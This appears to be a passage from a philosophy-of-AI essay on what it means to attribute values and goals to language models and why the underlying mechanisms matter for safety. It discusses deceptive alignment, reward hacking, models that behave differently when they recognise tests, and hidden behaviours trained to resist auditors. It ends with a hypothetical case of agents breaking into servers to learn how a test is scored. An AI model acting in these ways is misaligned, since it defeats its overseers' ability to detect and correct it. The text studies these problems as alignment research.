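Program C, with its two unconnected lists, is too simple a model of these results. A program D could have three lists, one for all requests, one for questions only and one for commands only. Each list gives w, x, y and z the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0. D adds the score from the common list to the score from the list for the request's format, so the totals are 6, 4, 2 and 0, and D makes the same choices as A, B and C.

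| Edit to D | Pairs reversed in questions | Pairs reversed in commands |
|---|---|---|
| Set w's common score to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set w's question score to 0 | 1 | 0 |

The common score for w is used in every choice that involves w, in both formats, so it satisfies the stricter definition of favouring w that program C failed. But without that score, w still has a total of 3 and beats y and z. If the definition also requires that removing the state eliminate w's advantage, no single state in program D fills the role.

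Amplifying a model's shared neurons does not show which of these definitions the model satisfies. An experiment closer to the edits in D would weaken those neurons, then measure whether the model expresses the value less often in both conditions and how much of the tendency remains in each.

### Understanding a value and acting on it

A model might also use different mechanisms to explain a value, to recognise it in a story and to make decisions based on it. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested this in six small models with ten values, such as equality, curiosity and courage. They trained a probe for each value on texts that discussed it in abstract terms. GPT-4o had scored every word in these texts from 0 to 6 for how strongly the word related to the value.

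They then applied the probes to descriptions of events and to reasoning about choices between two actions. One description, which never used the word "curiosity", was about children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. In all six models, texts about a value scored higher on that value's probe than on the probes for other values. The models therefore represent something in common when they process abstract discussions of a value and concrete examples of it.

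Steering along the probes' directions had less uniform results. It changed how often the models judged an event to be related to the value and how often they chose the action that fitted the value, but it had no significant effect on their judgements about abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may be stable anchors that steering does not move.

The researchers also mention a simpler explanation, that the models already gave most of the abstract texts a probability of relevance near 0 or 100 per cent. The researchers had left such cases out for events and decisions. Suppose steering always adds 1 to the log odds of judging a text relevant. A probability of 50 per cent then rises to 73 per cent, but 99 per cent rises only to 99.6, and 1 per cent only to 2.7. If half the abstract texts start at 99 per cent and half at 1 per cent, the average rises from 50 to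 about 51 per cent. The same representation could therefore serve all three tasks. To test this, researchers would need abstract texts whose probabilities are not already close to 0 or 100 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also observed that steering fails when it is too strong, so finding no effect at one strength is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a representation.

Even a representation that serves all three tasks need not be a state of valuing, since someone who opposes patriotism can still recognise it in a speech. Only the experiment on decisions tests whether the representation can favour one action over another, and steering might only have made the model treat the choice as a question about curiosity or equality. The results therefore support the claim that a model has one representation of each value concept more strongly than the claim that a single state makes it favour what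 the concept describes.

### Training in one value

A single change can also affect several values. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. They define values as behavioural traits that a model can express in text, so their attributions are behavioural. For each of 15 values, they collected pairs of replies in which only one reply expressed the value, and trained a separate copy of each of eight models to prefer that reply.

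They then had the models write about 212 political issues and used another model to list the values in the texts. The table shows how often texts by the base and instruct versions of one Mistral model expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values. Only the instruct version had been trained to follow instructions.

| Version | No change | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
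| Base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Instruct | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

In the base version, the prompt added only 0.3 percentage points on its own but 15.7 points after training, perhaps because the training pairs also taught the model to respond to instructions. In the instruct version, the prompt accounted for nearly all of the effect. So we can't assume that a prompt and training act through separate mechanisms, or that a value that shows up often in a model's writing has the same source in every model.

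When Arora and colleagues trained and prompted models to express one value, the models often expressed others too. Those trained for justice often also expressed fairness, and those trained for creativity also expressed innovation. There are at least three possible explanations. One state might fill both roles, the training pairs might have strengthened two separate states together, or the model that labelled the texts might have used two words for the same trait.

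Labels explain the effects on safety less easily. When Arora and colleagues gave the models harmful requests, those trained and prompted for honesty or empathy refused more often than the original models, while those trained and prompted for deception or violence refused less often. Inducing creativity reduced refusals even more. These side effects show that the values are linked in behaviour, but only experiments on the models' internals could establish whether they share a mechanism.

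The Ramsey method allows one state to fill two roles, because two of its variables can stand for the same state. The number of values people attribute to a model therefore need not match the number of mechanisms in it.

### Three readings of the attribution

Suppose one mechanism makes a model answer honestly when a prompt asks for honesty, and another does so when no prompt asks for it. A role functionalist can say that "values honesty" names a second-order property that the model has in both conditions. On this view, the value is multiply realized within one system.

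This reading is useful if the same predictions hold whichever mechanism is active. For example, whether or not it is prompted to be honest, a model might stay honest on new topics, resist flattery and give up honesty for the same competing aims. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* offers some support for this reading, since it finds neurons that contribute to both mechanisms.

"Values honesty" may also be ambiguous. People long used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike but differ chemically. "Values honesty" could likewise cover two values that produce the same answers in everyday use. The evidence for this would be that the two lead to different choices elsewhere and that nothing they share explains the resemblance. For example, unprompted honesty might weigh against a lie that a user requests, while prompted honesty gives way to the latest instruction. Honesty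 is not one of Schwartz's ten values, so the experiments do not test this, but the large overlap in their results for other values counts against complete ambiguity.

Or perhaps people had always meant a value to be a standing tendency, and the clauses for "values honesty" left that out. A tendency that vanishes when someone deletes a line from the system prompt would then not be one of the model's values, and the prompted mechanism would fill a different role, that of following instructions. To test this, researchers could delete the prompt, or add a conflicting instruction, and see whether the tendency remains. The direction common to the ten differences is evidence for this reading, because it affects obedience even in tasks unrelated to values.

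The results for Schwartz's values fit a combination of the first and third readings. The two mechanisms share a part that concerns the value, and the prompted mechanism also has a part that a more precise description of the role would exclude.

### How fine is too fine?

One can always add clauses to the description of a value's functional role until only one mechanism fits. *AI Wellbeing* notes that language agents can have beliefs and desires if the role of these states consists only of dispositions to behave and think in certain ways. Psychofunctionalists, who take the roles of these states from scientific psychology, may disagree because the internal workings of these agents differ so much from ours.

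Adding a clause to an attribution doesn't necessarily make it trivial. The clause "one edit changes the choices about w in both formats" excludes program C without mentioning scores or lists. Someone could propose this clause before seeing any code, and would need an experiment to learn that program B satisfies it.

The clause "The state is a 4 in the first position of a list" is different because it describes the state that fills the role, not what that state does. If the definition of favouring w includes this clause, any state that fills the role is by definition a 4 in that position. The attribution then picks out that mechanism only because the definition already specifies it.

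A subtler problem is that researchers can choose clauses about causes and effects after seeing the results, so that only their preferred mechanism fits. They can check whether the refined role is useful by testing predictions that its clauses do not already contain. Suppose they add the clause that the tendency must survive deletion of the prompt. If the mechanism that satisfies this clause also resists flattery better, the clause has marked a real difference between the mechanisms.

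Even a nontrivial refinement of the honesty role has a drawback. If only one model's mechanism can fill the role, nobody can use it to compare honesty in two models.

### What has the value?

The three readings assume that the prompted and unprompted mechanisms belong to the same thing. Chalmers discussed what that thing might be in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), which Congdon (2025) quotes at length in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Chalmers speaks of quasi-desires to avoid disputes about real mental states. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that desire, whether or not it has a mind. By his account, even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can have such states.

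Chalmers denies that we talk to the trained model. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain his reasons: a model is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different contexts. We do not talk to a piece of hardware either, since successive messages in a conversation may go to servers in different places, and one server can handle many conversations at once.

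A virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, avoids these problems. But a company's service may switch to another model partway through the conversation. Chalmers therefore prefers a thread, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. He compares this to memory.

Beckmann and Butlin object that when a new model takes over, it receives only the text and cannot use the previous model's cache. Suppose a model writing a couplet has planned to end a line with "rabbit" and has written "His hunger" so far. The new model might end the line with "habit" instead, because the plan was in the cache and not in the text. Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model probably produces a new mind, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

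Congdon raises another problem for threads. A prompt to play a villain can immediately reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, even within the same conversation. This suggests that the persona has the values. Beckmann and Butlin propose two such views. On one, a mind is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active. On the other, it is the set of mechanisms that contribute to behaviour whenever that persona is active, in any conversation with the model. They consider both views serious alternatives to the virtual instance and do not choose among the three.

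In a preliminary experiment, the researchers used a conversation that had led the model Qwen3-32B to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". They altered the cached activations for the model's earlier replies but left the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the altered model always called itself a language model, while the unaltered one always called itself a ghost. This suggests that stored activations help keep a persona active. But a new persona can also use what the old one left in the cache, so on the first persona view, a mind could begin with another mind's memories.

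In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) locate the mind outside the model. They argue that a character emerges from the exchange between a user and one or more models, in which each side predicts the other. Like Dennett, they hold that the character has beliefs and desires if attributing them gives the best compact explanation of the conversation.

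They draw a comparison with two friends who play a queen and a bard in Dungeons and Dragons. We could explain the game by the characters' desires, but the players' desires explain it equally well, and also explain what happens when someone steps out of character. So we don't need to suppose that the queen and the bard have minds. Keeling and Street think language models lack a coherent psychology apart from the characters they produce. If so, there is no player whose desires could replace the character's in the explanation.

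But Beckmann and Butlin's experiment changed how the character described itself without changing the text of the earlier conversation. Keeling and Street can reply that the character's later behaviour also changed, and that their theory is about patterns in behaviour. But the cause of the change was in the model's cache, so anyone who wants to know why the character has one pattern of desires rather than another has to examine the cache.

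The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects every candidate that lasts through a conversation. He thinks the persisting character is an illusion, because separate steps of processing have too little in common psychologically. On his view, an individual step could at most have a momentary preference.

The choice of bearer determines which states can occupy the honesty role.

| Bearer | Possible occupant | Can honesty that comes from a prompt count? |
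|---|---|---|
| Trained model | A state that favours honesty whatever the prompt | No |
| Persona across conversations | A mechanism that is active whenever the persona is | Only if the prompt brings out that persona |
| One model in one conversation | Any suitable state in that conversation, including one that the prompt caused | Yes, while it lasts |
| Thread | A different state each time the model changes | Yes, if each new model receives the prompt |
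| Character in Keeling and Street's sense | None needed, since the pattern is enough | Yes, if it is part of the pattern |

A value may seem to rest on two mechanisms only because we have counted two bearers of it as one. If we treat program C as two agents, one that answers questions and one that carries out commands, each has a single list of scores. Likewise, the intrinsic mechanism might belong to the default assistant and the prompted mechanism to a different persona that the prompt brings out.

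However, a short system prompt may not be enough to do that. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, which are more superficial. They cite evidence that an assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model in which researchers have induced the character more deeply does not. If a prompt that says "you value stimulation" creates only a role, the assistant has both mechanisms and is following an instruction when it uses the prompted one. This fits the finding that part of the prompted mechanism makes models more obedient.

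Dividing a system into more bearers of values can become trivial, just as refining roles can. According to Beckmann and Butlin, interpretationists such as Goldstein and Lederman want agents with simple, coherent desires but do not want to divide the system too finely. Without such a limit, we could describe program A as six agents, each with a preference about one pair of tasks, but this would add no predictions to those we can make from A's table of verdicts.

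## When does the mechanism behind a value matter for safety?

Two AI systems can pass the same tests for different internal reasons. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have long argued over whether such differences matter. Whether they matter depends on why someone attributes a value or goal to a system. They may want to predict what it will do in familiar situations, predict what it will do in new ones, or change the system.

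### Apparent and internal objectives

The early and influential paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the objective a system appears to pursue from one it represents internally. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour.

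Training is also a search, in which a learning algorithm adjusts a network's weights until the network does well on some criterion, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. The resulting network may itself be an optimiser, in which case it has its own objective, the mesa-objective, which no programmer wrote. The behavioural objective is the one that perfect inference from the system's behaviour would recover. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, but it is the trivial and uninformative one of doing exactly what it does.

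Programs A and B make the same choices, so they have the same behavioural objective. B comes closer to having a mesa-objective because it compares stored scores, while A only looks up verdicts.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in these mazes. If the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might go to a door or to something red, depending on which objective it learned. They also describe deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues the base objective during training only as a means to some other end, so that its good behaviour would be a product of the wrong objective.

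"Risks from Learned Optimization" assumes that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but acknowledges that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. A network could have no mesa-objective and still behave badly in new situations.

### Is goal-directedness a matter of behaviour?

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi defended a purely behavioural view of goal-directedness. He argued that people ask whether a system is goal-directed because they want to predict how safe and useful it will be, and that its safety and usefulness depend only on what it does. On his view, two systems that would do the same thing in every possible situation should count as equally goal-directed, even if one of them is a giant lookup table.

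Critics replied that this does not follow. A bridge's safety depends only on how much weight it can bear. Rust helps predict this, even though two equally strong bridges can have different amounts of rust. Similarly, goals may help predict behaviour because they are among its causes. One critic compared goals to anger, since someone can be angry without hitting anyone, or pretend to be angry, yet knowing that a person is angry is still useful. Shimi answered that if a person would act the same way in all situations whether the anger was real or pretended, the difference wouldn't matter for predicting a punch.

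Another objection was that nobody will ever meet two generally intelligent systems that work differently but behave identically everywhere, so the case should not shape our concepts. In practice, observers see only some of a system's behaviour. The Go program AlphaGo searched through possible continuations of a game, but one of its networks could play well without search. Someone who had watched both the full program and the network play might not notice that only one of them searched, but knowing this would help to predict their moves in positions neither had yet faced.

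In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi stressed that knowing a system's structure is probably the only tractable way to predict what it will do, but he still thought that behaviour is what we care about. He pointed out that even a structural definition of goal-directedness limits how a goal-directed system can behave. When a commenter asked about a system that temporarily behaves differently to deceive people, Shimi replied that it must eventually act on its goal if it is to achieve it. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it is little help to people who have to decide, before the system acts on its goal, whether to release it.

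Others developed a mechanistic account, in which a system is goal-directed to the extent that one can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. They applied the same distinction to honesty, calling people behaviourally honest if they tend to tell the truth and mechanistically honest if they value telling it.

A later online debate asked whether alignment is purely functional, meaning that only a system's outputs matter. Participants considered a system in which one process proposes harmful acts and another always cancels them. Some thought the system was aligned, since people also imagine terrible options in order to reject them. Others thought that harmful proposals were already a fault, or that a system's internal states might matter for its own sake if it could suffer. For safety purposes, the system is harmless as long as the second process works, but predicting when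 it might fail requires knowing that there are two processes.

More recent work has continued in both directions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures how readily models use their capabilities. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one.

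Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move towards a goal square in grids described in text. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs but picked up the useless key in 17 per cent, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. These moves alone do not show whether the model favoured keys or had misjudged what the key was for.

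Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to read the positions of the model and the goal from the model's activations. They found a rough internal map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A move that looks like a failure to pursue the goal may therefore make sense given where the model represents the goal.

### Familiar cases

Observing a system's behaviour is usually enough to predict what it will do in situations like those already tested. Suppose a model tells no lies in 10,000 conversations drawn at random from its normal use. We can then be 95 per cent confident that it lies in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such conversations. The calculation is the same whether the model favours truth, favours approval or follows an instruction.

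The calculation assumes that future conversations will come from the same source as the tested ones. If new users make different requests, or the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, the result no longer applies.

### New cases and the wrong goal

To predict what a system will do in new situations, we need a reason to expect its past behaviour to continue. The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) recommends asking how well we can predict a system by treating it as an agent, rather than whether it really is one. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected in a comment that arguments about AI risk concern behaviour nobody has seen, and that the past success of treating a system as an agent does not explain why this should keep working in very different circumstances. jbkjr replied that we can also require the predictions to hold in new situations, but agreed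 that a model that met this requirement would probably have to reflect the causes of the behaviour.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed how such predictions can fail. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

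At least three goals fit the agent's success in training: reaching the coin, moving right and reaching the wall. Because the coin was beside the wall, all three led to the same moves and the same reward. Moving the coin ruled out the coin as the goal. To separate the other two, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. An agent that aimed for the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but this one went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

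Inspecting the agent's internals could also have misled an observer. The training method used two components, a critic that estimates how much reward to expect and an actor that learns to choose moves the critic rates highly. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. A researcher who took these estimates to be the agent's values would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall. But the actor chooses the finished agent's moves, so the critic's estimates, though they looked like values, did not fill the part of a value's functional role that involves guiding choice.

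Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate a mesa-optimiser. The agent may have had no internal representation of a goal, only a strong tendency to move right.

The researchers largely fixed the problem without using any knowledge of the agent's internal workings. When they placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at finding it in new places. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to collect them throughout it. But the researchers could vary the coin's position only because they had already distinguished the coin from the end of the level. The remedy was also harder to apply in a maze, where an agent trained to find cheese near one corner kept using the corner as a guide until the area that could contain the cheese was quite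 large.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this general problem goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. It also arises in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A, and the models learned to favour that position instead of the correct answer. The training also separated the models' written reasoning from the answers they selected, so reading the reasoning may not reveal which goal a model has learned.

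### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a similar failure into language models in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, two ways of responding to multiple-choice questions. As "Alice", it correctly answered questions labeled A and refused questions labeled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels.

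After this first stage, the model answered under each name about half the time, and its accuracy was 40 per cent with either label. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose to 63 per cent, close to the original model's 65 per cent, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell to zero. The model nearly always answered as Alice. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

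Barzdukas and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which training leaves each way of responding unchanged and alters only how often the system uses it. Let wᵢ be the share of replies that come from policy i, a way of responding, and rᵢ the average reward that policy earns on the training questions. The average reward overall is R̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Each policy also has a number ηᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to e^ηᵢ, so a higher number means a larger share. Training changes this number at the rate:

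dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄)

Suppose the two policies have equal shares, Alice gets 60 per cent of the questions labelled A right, and Bob refuses them all. Then R̄ = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. Alice's number rises at the rate 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. With enough training, almost every reply comes from Alice, so accuracy rises from 30 to 60 per cent under label A and falls from 30 per cent to zero under label B.

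Barzdukas and colleagues call their set-up artificial, and refusing questions under one label is very different from having a value. But language models can also detect subtler differences than labels, and the paper cites extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. If a model behaved one way in training and another way elsewhere, rewarding its good behaviour in training might only teach it to recognise more reliably when it was in training.

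Repeating the training on newer tasks may not solve this. In another experiment, the researchers gave tasks dates from 2024 to 2027. Training on tasks dated 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks but not on tasks dated 2026 or 2027, and further training on the 2026 tasks did not improve performance on the 2027 tasks.

### Changing a value

The mechanism matters most directly when someone wants to change a value, as the one-edit test on programs A, B and C suggests. Suppose w stands for forging a signature, and a developer wants the program to stop favouring it. Six requests involve w, because it appears in three pairs and each pair comes in two formats. The developer trains the program on only one of these requests, which asks whether it prefers w or z, until it answers z. Training could produce that answer in several ways.

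| Program | Change that training makes | Requests in which w now loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reverse the verdict on w and z | 2 of 6 |
| B | Lower w's score to 0 | 6 of 6 |
| B | Raise z's score to 5 | 2 of 6 |
| C | Lower w's score to 0 in the list for questions | 3 of 6 |
| C | Raise z's score to 5 in the list for questions | 1 of 6 |

The program gives the desired answer in every row, but only one of these changes removes its preference for forgery. Knowing that the program is B narrows the possible results, but the result also depends on which score training changes.

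The developer could train on all six requests, but a language model faces far too many requests for that. The case of Alice and Bob shows how the same training can have different results in models that behave alike. A model might refuse half of all questions at random, whatever their label, and answer 60 per cent of the others correctly. Apart from the names, its answers to single questions would look the same as those of an equal mixture of Alice and Bob. Rewarding correct answers under label A would probably teach this model to refuse less often under both labels, whereas the same rewards lead the mixture to refuse every question labelled B.

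Editing a model's activations carries a similar risk. Steering along one direction strongly controlled Gemma-3-27B's choices, but removing that direction hardly changed its preferences. A developer who had seen the steering results might have expected the removal to erase them.

### Finding a hidden behaviour

Developers have to find a tendency before they can correct it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for finding tendencies in 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or showing a secret geopolitical loyalty. The researchers trained half of the versions on conversations that displayed the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had supposedly displayed it. They then used one of two methods to train each version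 not to confess.

An AI agent investigated each version by chatting with it and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The table shows its results when it also had one of four other tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Have the model continue ordinary text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
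| Have it write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Dictate the first words of its reply | 51.6% |
| Steer its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three techniques work from outside the model, and each used many varied prompts supplied by another language model. Marks and colleagues introduced the second in 2025. Tools that read or altered activations helped less. Five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the versions trained on documents with the weaker method of preventing confessions, but made almost no difference on those trained on conversations.

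These results count against the idea that looking inside a system is always the best way to find a problem. They are weaker evidence on whether mechanisms matter, because the agent only had to name a behaviour and could have done so without learning what produced it. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools often revealed useful evidence that the agent ignored, mistook for noise or failed to turn into a good guess.

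How a version had acquired its behaviour made a large difference to the agent's success, even with tools that worked from outside the model. With the best of these tools, the agent succeeded in more than 80 per cent of its attempts on versions trained on documents, but the gains were much smaller on versions trained on conversations. Training on documents may have taught a model statements about its own behaviour, which an investigator can then get it to write down, whereas training on conversations could produce the behaviour without teaching the model to describe it. If so, the same behavioural attribution can be true of two versions, but the mechanism behind it determines how easily an auditor can discover the behaviour.

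### What if we knew every response?

Someone who holds the behavioural view can answer that these are all cases of incomplete knowledge. A person who knew what the CoinRun agent would do in every possible level would already know that it would run past the coin. Knowing the mechanism would not improve their predictions of its behaviour.

This is correct, but it covers only prediction. A complete record of responses would have identical entries for programs A, B and C, and it would not show what an edit to each would do. One could extend the record to include the effects of every possible edit. But it would then no longer be purely behavioural, because it would describe the effects of changing particular internal parts, which is how a functional role describes an internal state.

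The effects of training are a harder case, because a trainer need not know which parts of a model change. One could treat a model and its learning algorithm as one system whose inputs include training data and whose outputs include later answers. The behavioural view could then cover training, but it would need a much longer record of inputs and outputs. That record would differ between the mixture of Alice and Bob and the model that refuses at random, although the two respond alike before training.

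Nobody can compile either record by testing, because the possible prompts, like the conversations on Block's list, are far too numerous. Developers can run a model on any prompt without understanding how it works, but they get only one response at a time and don't learn which prompts to try.

One could instead infer the remaining responses from a well-chosen sample. Arghal and colleagues list assumptions under which behavioural experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal: the environment is fully observable, the agent pursues its goal optimally, it generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design environments to test it in. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. Perfect generalisation is an especially awkward assumption here, because safety researchers often want to find out whether a tendency will carry over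 to new environments.

Knowing a mechanism can replace a great deal of testing. Someone who has read the scores in a program like B and knows that it always picks the higher one can work out every choice it will make. No account this simple is available for a language model, and a partial account can be wrong, as with the CoinRun critic. Researchers therefore still need to check predictions from a mechanism against behaviour. But they can also use an account of the mechanism to find new situations worth testing, including some that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

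### Motives after an incident

Investigators face the same choice of claims when they explain what AI agents have already done. Suppose they conclude from a group of agents' messages and actions that the agents broke into a company's servers mainly to learn how a test was scored, not to steal the answers. This conclusion is most safely read as a claim about a pattern. It implies, for example, that the agents would probably have left the servers alone if they had already known the scoring rules, and the investigators could test this by running similar agents with the rules in their instructions.

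The claim would be stronger if it meant that an internal state representing this aim had caused the break-in. The agents' messages would be some evidence for that, but models' accounts of themselves do not always match what they do. The developer may need to know only the pattern if it plans to prevent another break-in by giving agents the scoring rules. If it plans to train the motive out of them, it also needs to know whether the same mechanism would lead them to break into servers for other reasons.
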